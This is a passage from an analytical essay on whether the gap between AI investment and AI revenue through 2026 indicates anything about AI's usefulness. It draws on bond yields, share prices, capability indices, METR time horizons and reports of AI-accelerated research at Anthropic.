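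Borrowing further lowers the chance of success needed to justify the investment. If the company puts up $20 billion and borrows the other $80 billion, its shareholders can lose only $20 billion. If AI succeeds, they keep $1,420 billion after repaying the loan. Ignoring interest, they break even at about a 1.4% chance of success, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

Lenders who understand this will charge high interest. CoreWeave borrows heavily to build data centres and rents out the computing. Its bonds were yielding almost 18% in late November 2026, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). A yield that high means lenders see a serious risk that they won't be repaid.

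Spending is better evidence of confidence when a loss would threaten the company. Wachter and Wachter think even the five large companies risk bankruptcy if their profits don't grow to match their investment. If they are right, executives probably believe the chance of success is well above 5%. But many executives would keep most of their wealth if their company failed, so they may accept risks that its shareholders would not.

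### The fear of building too little

The hyperscalers also have a reason to invest that doesn't depend on new revenue. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could find other uses for any surplus capacity. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that moving too slowly was the higher risk.

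An invented example shows how this fear can lead to spending that raises nobody's profit. Two companies each earn $100 billion a year from their existing customers. Each can spend $50 billion on AI. If only one does, it takes customers worth $80 billion from the other. If both do, their customers stay where they are. The table shows what one company earns in each case.

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
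|---|---|---|
| **Company builds** | $50 billion | $130 billion |
| **Company does not build** | $20 billion | $100 billion |

Each company earns more by building, whatever its rival does. So both build, and each earns $50 billion instead of the $100 billion it would have earned if neither had. Together they have spent $100 billion on AI and gained no revenue, though neither made a mistake. Anyone who took their spending as a forecast of new AI revenue would be badly wrong.

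The spending shows that both companies expect to lose customers to a rival with better AI. That is some evidence that AI is useful, but customers might switch search engines even for a modest improvement.

Wachter and Wachter consider a related explanation, in which several companies race for a market that only one can win. Each invests as if it might get most of the customers, so together they build too much. Even if each company plans as though it will be the only survivor, they find that the spending implies productivity gains ranging from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. But they assume that all of the spending is an attempt to produce more, so they can't rule out that companies are spending much of it to protect their existing profits.

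### A model that recommends $25 trillion

Some economists think the world is investing far too little in AI. *GATE* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, models an economy in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these allow AI to do a larger share of the world's tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximise people's total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for somewhat less.

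*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner in its model would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The four hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 3% of that $25 trillion.

The planner in GATE invests so much mainly because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and AI could eventually do much of their work. If AI could do all of it, having it six months earlier would be worth up to $25 trillion. That justifies investing enormous sums before AI produces anything, so in GATE a huge gap between spending and revenue is a normal part of a successful transition.

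The result depends on very strong assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and innovation, and that it can replace people without extra equipment such as robots. In the standard version, the planner also knows exactly what each investment will achieve and doesn't care who earns the profit, and companies adopt AI without delay.

Epoch AI's researchers relaxed some of these assumptions. The planner's investment barely fell when developers captured only part of the value of their research. It fell to around 15% of world output when the planner also thought there was a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks. That is still more than twenty times what the hyperscalers plan to spend.

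Potlogea and Ho use the model for rough insights, and they consider its standard forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still take the model as some evidence that the world invests too little, but acknowledge that actual investors may have noticed something important that it leaves out.

GATE can show how much investment could make sense if AI could do nearly all work. It isn't evidence that AI will do so, because that is one of the model's assumptions. Anyone who treats spending as a measure of what investors believe also has to explain why it is so low by GATE's standard. The obvious explanation is that most investors don't expect full automation soon, or don't expect to keep much of its value.

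### The interest-rate test

Bond markets provide evidence about what investors expect for the whole economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. The standard formula is:

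r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The symbol *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. When their consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1 and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2.

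Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. If people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If they expect growth of 10%, it is 1% + 1 × 10% = 11%. Economists mostly use values of *γ* between 0.5 and 5, and the predicted rise is large even near the bottom of that range.

| Value of *γ* | Real rate with 2% growth | Real rate with 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
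| 2 | 5% | 21% |

Chow and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that raises growth above 30% a year. Growth of 30% would imply a real interest rate of 31% if *γ* is 1.

Fear of a catastrophe should also raise interest rates. If people think there is a 3% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, then money they save for next year has a 3% chance of being useless. That adds about three percentage points to *ρ* and therefore to the interest rate. Some people might keep saving in case they survive, but they would still have a stronger reason than before to spend now.

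Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth increases future profits, but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today, and fear of extinction also lowers share prices. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to look at bonds. Using forecasts for 89 countries, they found that real interest rates tended to be higher when expected growth was higher. The differences in growth were ordinary, so the prediction that growth of 10% or 30% would also come with higher rates still rests on theory.

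When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed the test in early 2023, real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were making a very large mistake.

### What interest rates show now

Long-term real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues proposed their test. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026, up from roughly 1.5% at the time of the proposal. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, a real rate of 2.7% corresponds to expected growth of 1.7% a year, which is quite ordinary.

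The rise in interest rates has many possible causes besides faster expected growth. Governments have borrowed heavily, and technology companies now borrow large sums to build data centres. This borrowing can push up rates whether or not the data centres ever pay for themselves. Ordinary bond yields also include expected inflation. The ten-year American yield was 4.82% on 25 November 2026, when new figures showed that American inflation had risen in October, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). The yield had fallen by 0.08 percentage points that day because nervous investors moved money from shares into government debt.

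Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but poor evidence that they consider it impossible. Suppose growth will be 2% a year for twenty years and might then jump to 10%. The price of a 30-year bond is the average of its prices with and without the jump, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1, the bond's real yields are as follows.

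| Chance that growth jumps to 10% after 20 years | Yield on a 30-year inflation-protected bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5.7% |

A 10% chance raises the yield by only 0.2 points, too little to separate from the other influences on interest rates. Yet the same chance was enough to justify the $100 billion data centres in the earlier example, so low interest rates are consistent with very heavy investment.

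Uncertainty could further weaken the effect of expected growth on interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth eventually averages about 7% a year, but the real interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The growth comes in rare jumps that may not happen, so people keep saving in case the jumps don't come.

New products could also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues discuss the possibility that AI leads to products so valuable that people still want extra money when they are rich. Someone who expects twenty more years of healthy life to be on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing".

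Other effects would strengthen the test. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) considers a future in which people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much automated labour they control. He calculates that competition for wealth would raise interest rates substantially before it arrives.

Investors may also be wrong about AI. A trader who was sure that growth would explode in twenty years could bet on higher interest rates, but might have to wait many years for other investors to agree. Someone who bet on human extinction would not be alive to spend the winnings.

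### Bond yields around model releases

*What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) avoids some of these problems by studying how yields change when laboratories release new models. It reports that long-term US yields fell around major releases in 2023 and 2024, typically by more than 0.1 percentage points. The formula predicts that yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth.

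*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) extended the study to 30 releases from four laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, again fell and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

The fall in yields is hard to interpret because it can support nearly opposite conclusions. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi thought investors had lowered their expectations of growth, their estimates of the chance of an extreme outcome, or both, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). The blogger himaginary's *市場は転換的なAIを信じているのか?* (2025) quotes a further possibility from their conclusion, that investors had become less certain about future consumption. By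 July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi thought the results suggested that investors may take transformative AI seriously.

If good news about AI lowers yields, greater uncertainty seems the most natural explanation. People who think they might either become very rich or lose their job because of AI have a reason to save more, and government bonds are a safe way to save. Partly for this reason, the investment firm PIMCO expects AI to lower interest rates for some years.

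Falling government bond yields could also be a sign of optimism about growth. If AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue will rise and government debt will be easier to repay, so investors may accept a lower yield. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2–0.4 percentage points of any rise in American rates. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields are bad news for AI.

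Thirty releases is a small sample, and bond yields also react to other news. Andrews and Farboodi use statistical tests suited to small samples, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation but doesn't identify the cause. A change of 0.1 points is also small, since the ten-year yield moved nearly that much on 25 November alone.

### AI shares in the autumn of 2026

Share prices react to news about AI much more strongly than bond prices do. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then began to fall. OpenAI had been seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. By the end of October it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*.

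CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually raised less than half of the original $30 billion. But Under30CEO's *OpenAI Valuation Pressure Grows as Its Mega Round Stalls* (2026) describes OpenAI as still trying to complete the round in early December, after giving investors more time. Even the lower valuation was 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money in March. Investors cut the valuation just after a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue grew by about half.

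AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections and voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States is expected to add in 2028 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*).

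Two weeks later, Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had first proposed (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Less than a week later, they traded as low as $73.85.

| Anthropic's shares | Price | Value of the company |
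|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| Opening price, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| First-day close | about $97 | about $1.75 trillion |
| Low on 25 November | $73.85 | about $1.3 trillion |

The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's value fell below $1 trillion on 25 November, but that doesn't fit the other figures. If the company was worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, its value would drop below $1 trillion only if the price fell below about $55. Even at its lowest, Anthropic was worth over a third more than the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May.

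Other AI companies also lost much of their value. By 25 November, an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June record, and Alphabet's shares were about 35% below their midyear level. Technology shares fell again on 4 December. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that Nvidia lost 7.36% as investors questioned whether AI revenue could cover the cost of the infrastructure.

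### What a share price combines

Anthropic's share price fell by a third in less than a week, from its opening price to its low, without a matching fall in Claude's usefulness. A share price is an estimate of all the profit a company will make for its owners, reduced to account for risk and delay. Demand for the company's products is only one of the things that affect the price.

A simple formula values a company by dividing next year's profit by the difference between the return investors require and the profit growth rate they expect. Suppose a company will earn a profit of $30 billion next year, investors require a return of 9%, and they expect profit to grow by 7% a year. The company is worth $30 billion / (0.09 − 0.07) = $1,500 billion. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects this value.

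| Change | Company's value |
|---|---|
| None | $1,500 billion |
| Customers find fewer uses for AI, so profit grows by 6.5% a year | $1,200 billion |
| Interest rates rise, so investors require 9.5% | $1,200 billion |
| Cheaper rivals reduce next year's profit to $20 billion | $1,000 billion |
| New rules delay all profit by two years | $1,263 billion |

An AI company's share price can fall because demand is weaker than expected, interest rates rise, or rivals charge less. Only weaker demand means that people find AI less useful than investors had expected. Higher interest rates can reduce the company's value by just as much, and cheaper rivals leave customers better off. Someone who sees only the fall in the share price can't tell which has happened.

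All of these influences were present in autumn 2026. CNA attributes the November fall partly to the election result, new tariffs, rising inflation and concern about debt. Derek Halpenny, head of global markets research at the bank MUFG, told The Irish Times that higher interest rates were the real problem because they made it harder to finance the expansion of AI. Baker, writing in Truthdig, called the fall "a good beginning" and attributed it mainly to competition from cheap models.

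High share prices are no better a measure of usefulness. Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, so a fairly small group of buyers determined its first price. The research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy whatever is in the index, without judging whether AI is useful. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares separately to companies including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which sell it chips or computing and so gain when it has more to spend.

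Falling share prices are limited evidence of weak demand, because shares also fall after companies raise their revenue forecasts. Shares in HPE, which makes servers for AI, fell 16.3% after it raised its revenue forecast, and shares in its competitor Dell fell 5.7% after it raised its forecasts for the third time in a year. Shares in Ambarella, a small chip company, did fall by a fifth after it forecast less revenue than analysts expected.

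## Capability tests compared with the finances over time

A company's models do not get worse when its share price falls by a third in a week. If weak finances were a sign of weak technology, progress should have slowed after critics pointed to a large gap between spending and revenue. The first chance to check this came soon after Marcus wrote about DeepMind's losses.

### DeepMind after its 2018 loss

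DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018. In December of that year, its program AlphaFold won a contest for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's predictions for the harder proteins were too rough for most purposes. Two years later, a redesigned version scored a median of 92.4 out of 100, and the contest's organisers regard about 90 as comparable with laboratory results. DeepMind later published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

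Anyone who inferred from DeepMind's 2018 loss that its research was going nowhere would have been badly wrong. Marcus's criticism holds up better, because he was writing about reinforcement learning, and AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out. AlphaFold also built in a lot of existing knowledge about biology, which is closer to what he recommended. Even after AlphaFold succeeded, DeepMind's revenue did not reflect the value of its predictions, because the company gave them away.

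### Two measures of what models can do

For the years since ChatGPT, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a broader comparison. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind GATE, combines results from many tests by estimating one rating for each model and one difficulty for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's rating, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model rated 150 should score 50%, one rated 160 should score 73%, and one rated 170 should score 88%. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests.

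The index's units are arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the data, Epoch AI sets GPT-5's rating to 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 130, so a rating is meaningful only when compared with another model's. Epoch also re-estimates the whole index as it adds tests, which can move old ratings by a few points. Epoch reports that the best rating has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Epoch's *Data Insights* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026, with a rating of 166.

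METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is easier to picture. METR records how long skilled people take over a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR had to combine three sets of tasks to cover six years of models, because any single test is either too hard for the early ones or too easy for the later ones. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to a full working day or more.

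GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and GPT-5's was about three and a half hours in August 2025. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and estimated its horizon as "at least" 16 hours, because METR has too few longer tasks to measure beyond that. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

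### Progress after each revenue gap

The critics measured different things, so the amounts in this table do not form a series. The ratings come from Epoch and the time horizons from METR.

| Date | The gap as critics stated it | What models could do then | What models could do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018 | Rough predictions of protein shapes | Near-laboratory accuracy (November 2020) |
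| September 2023 | One year's chips need $200 billion in revenue | GPT-4: rating 126, horizon 4 minutes | o1-mini: rating 137 (September 2024) |
| June 2024 | One year's chips need $600 billion in revenue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: rating 130 | o3: rating 147 (April 2025) |
| Mid-2025 | $560 billion of spending for $35 billion of revenue | GPT-5: rating 150, horizon 3.5 hours | GPT-6 Astra: rating 166 (September 2026) |
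| September 2026 | Spending since 2024 exceeds AI revenue by nearly $1 trillion | GPT-6 Astra: rating 166 | Not yet known |

Models improved after each of the first four gaps. The nearest thing to a stall is the year to March 2024, since METR's revised figures give Claude 3 Opus, released that month, the same four-minute horizon as the original GPT-4. A reader who took Cahn's 2023 essay as a sign of a plateau would have seemed right for some months. (Cahn didn't predict one. The inference from a gap to stalled technology is mostly other people's.)

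Four cases are not many. Suppose a stall follows half of all such gaps if gaps are a sign of useless models, and a fifth if they are not. Four gaps without a stall are then 6.6 times as likely if gaps are not a sign of useless models. But three of the four come from a single boom, in which the same few companies kept improving the same kind of model. If those three count as one case, the ratio falls to about 2.6, which is only modest evidence that gaps are unrelated to usefulness.

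A large gap between spending and revenue is also a reason to expect later progress, because the spending that widens the gap buys the computing used to train the next models. But all of these cases come from years in which investors kept paying, so they can't show what happens when investors stop.

### Does capability predict revenue?

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, reports in its August 2026 forecast that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. A rise of *x* points therefore multiplies revenue by 10^(*x*/15). A year's progress at the recent rate of 14 points would multiply it by 8.6.

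Industry-wide revenue fits this rule less well. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing about eightfold a year in 2026. If the index rose by 14 points a year throughout, revenue grew at a rate of tenfold for every 21 points in 2025 and every 15 or 16 points in 2026. Todd attributes much of the change to Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and had become a larger share of the total.

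Anthropic's history shows that growth of that kind need not depend much on the index. Mint gives Anthropic's 2023 revenue as $41 million, so revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024. A company that small can grow tenfold mainly by finding its first customers or taking other companies' customers, but the same growth becomes much harder as the company gets larger. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. Another year on the tenfold rule would take Anthropic's annualized revenue from $68 billion to about $580 billion.

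The forecasters at AI Futures expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year even if the index kept rising as fast. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 4.7-fold a year, which is slightly below their range. They acknowledge that the rule leaves out a company's margin and the share of its computing it uses to serve customers, and that revenue might not grow exponentially with the index.

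Another problem is that almost any two quantities that rise steadily for three years will appear related. The relationship also runs partly from revenue to capability, because revenue pays for the computing that improves the models. Comparing companies at a single moment would avoid the problem of shared upward trends, but in that comparison the index ratings don't match revenue well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall rating in September 2026, two points above Claude Fable 5.1, yet Anthropic had much higher revenue than OpenAI that quarter. Epoch's separate rating for software engineering puts Claude ahead, 167 to 164, and programming is a large part of what Anthropic sells. However, differences of two or three points are within the index's margin of error, and quarterly revenue mostly reflects models that were on sale before September.

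The index has indicated the direction of revenue fairly well but its rate of change poorly. This is still some evidence against the view that test scores have nothing to do with what customers will pay for.

### Why high scores can bring in little money

A 50% success rate is not much use to most employers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, its horizon was about 7 minutes at 90% and 2 minutes at 95%. Newer models have longer horizons at every success rate, but the horizon still falls steeply as the required rate rises.

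Suppose an employer pays an employee $100 to do a job. If a model attempts the job first, the employer pays the employee $40 to check the result and another $100 to redo the job if the model got it wrong. The employer would therefore pay at most $100 − $40 − $100 × (the chance of failure) for the model's attempt.

| Model's success rate | Most the employer would pay per attempt |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | $0 |
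| 50% | $10 |
| 80% | $40 |
| 95% | $55 |

In this example, a model that gets the job right 40% of the time is worth nothing, and improving from 50% to 80% quadruples its value. Revenue can therefore stay near zero through years of improvement and then rise quickly. This may be part of what happened in programming, where programmers can easily check a model's work by running the code.

The length of task a model can complete depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of an AI company than on METR's. So a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might manage a five-week software project that is easy to check, but only three to five hours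 of ordinary company work.

One likely reason is that laboratories train models on problems with answers that a computer can mark, because this makes it easy to reward correct answers. Test designers prefer such problems for much the same reason, so a rising score partly measures how closely the test resembles the training. A computer cannot mark a memo to a difficult client in this way. AI tests have long had this problem. According to Second Thoughts, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 while remaining useless for most tasks.

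Tests also tend to supply all the information a model needs. In an office, the right answer may depend on information the model doesn't have, such as what a customer said last spring or why a colleague abandoned the obvious design. The engineers at AKE Technologies had a similar problem when their agent had no access to the workstation where they tested their robots.

All of this helps explain how capable models can earn little, but part of the explanation supports the sceptics. If time horizons on real company work are two or three times shorter than METR's figures, test results have made models look more useful than they are.

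### Research that laboratories don't sell

Revenue also excludes the work that models do inside the laboratories. Anthropic records revenue when it sells Claude's work to a customer, but only a computing cost when its own researchers use Claude. The more useful Claude is inside the company, the larger the company's loss may therefore be.

Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have its models help build better models, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it could probably have sold much of the computing it uses for research and internal work at a large profit. It presumably expects that work to be worth more than the sales it gave up, though it could be wrong.

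Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This figure calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Mint adds that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month. That can't last long, since monthly doubling would multiply the value of that use by about 4,000 in a year. The figure also measures only how much researchers use the agents, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang showed how little extra code can end up in finished software.

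A better question is whether research has become faster. Until November, the published estimates were below a twofold speedup. Zvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the rate of progress at at least 1.5 times its earlier level in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the equivalent document for Haiku 5.5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR's staff. They had spent eleven weeks inside the company, looking at internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying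 result, a rate 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A lasting doubling is therefore plausible but not established. Other reasonable analyses of the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier ratings were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its rivals tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

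Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could give other developers "a road map". KSL also reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, so there is some reason to doubt the low earlier estimates too.

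METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's next forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from this that AI alone produced a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks this is somewhat less likely than not. The AI Futures Project's forecast changed this much because of one heavily redacted report, so it could easily change back.

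### Why AI research might speed up first

If AI transforms some kind of work early, AI research is a good candidate. The people who use the models there also built them, so they know what the models do badly, and they don't need a purchasing department's approval. Many of their tasks involve changing a program and seeing whether a number improves, and models do best at work that is easy to check. Laboratories can also use models before anyone else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Customers can't pay for a model they can't use, so revenue would lag behind ability even if every buyer were quick and well informed.

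But what happens inside a laboratory may not happen elsewhere. The economist Benjamin Moll, cited in Fortune (2026), thinks AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. He compares them with the industry insiders who made the same mistake during Germany's gas crisis in 2022.

Employees' estimates of their productivity add little evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.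 Such estimates deserve strict scrutiny because developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

The 12-fold figure and METR's estimate of 2 could both be right. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12), which equals 2 when *f* is about 55%. The other 45% might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. But the polls can't confirm this explanation, since a threefold gain on 75% of the work would also double the overall speed.

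### What happens if the money runs out

A revenue gap can affect the development of new models, whatever it shows about the usefulness of current ones. Training requires computing power, and about half of the money OpenAI spends on computing still comes from sources other than sales. If investors conclude that revenue will never cover the costs, they will stop making up the difference, and the next models will come later.

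In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel expects the two laboratories to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027. He estimates that capital expenditure on AI will be around $2 trillion that year, so the laboratories can't pay for the expansion with their own cash. He is optimistic about their finances, and mentions a belief that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion that quarter.

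A hypothetical calculation shows roughly how much a shortage of money could matter. Suppose that computing grows 2.5-fold a year, about the rate Epoch AI finds for new capacity, and that this growth accounts for half of the index's gain of 14 points a year, with better methods accounting for the rest.

| Yearly growth in computing | Points gained a year | Time to gain 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 14 | 2.9 years |
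| 1.5-fold | 10 | 4 years |
| None | 7 | 5.7 years |

GPT-6 Astra is forty points above GPT-4. Even if computing stopped growing completely, the time needed to gain another forty points would only double. The delay would probably be longer than that, because researchers need computing to find better methods, but it could be much shorter if AI keeps making research faster.

Some forecasters expected scaling to slow even without a financial crisis. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR revised its figures in early 2026, predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending. A laboratory that uses 2% of its training computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without buying more chips. A laboratory that already uses 50% can at most double it.

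The slowdown hadn't appeared on Epoch AI's index by September 2026. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of bottlenecks in methods, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it wasn't confident, and it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Money also buys more than it used to. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

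A loss of funding would take time to slow training. According to Zvi's account of the prospectus, Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts, which run for seven to ten years, and builders will mostly finish the data centres they have started. OpenAI would have to cut its spending soon, but Anthropic has large cash reserves and roughly breaks even, so it might be able to rent computing cheaply from owners who had lost other customers.

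If that happened, critics could point to a large revenue gap followed by slower progress, which has not happened in the years since 2019. This would still not show that the models had been useless. Whether customers kept paying for existing models would be better evidence.
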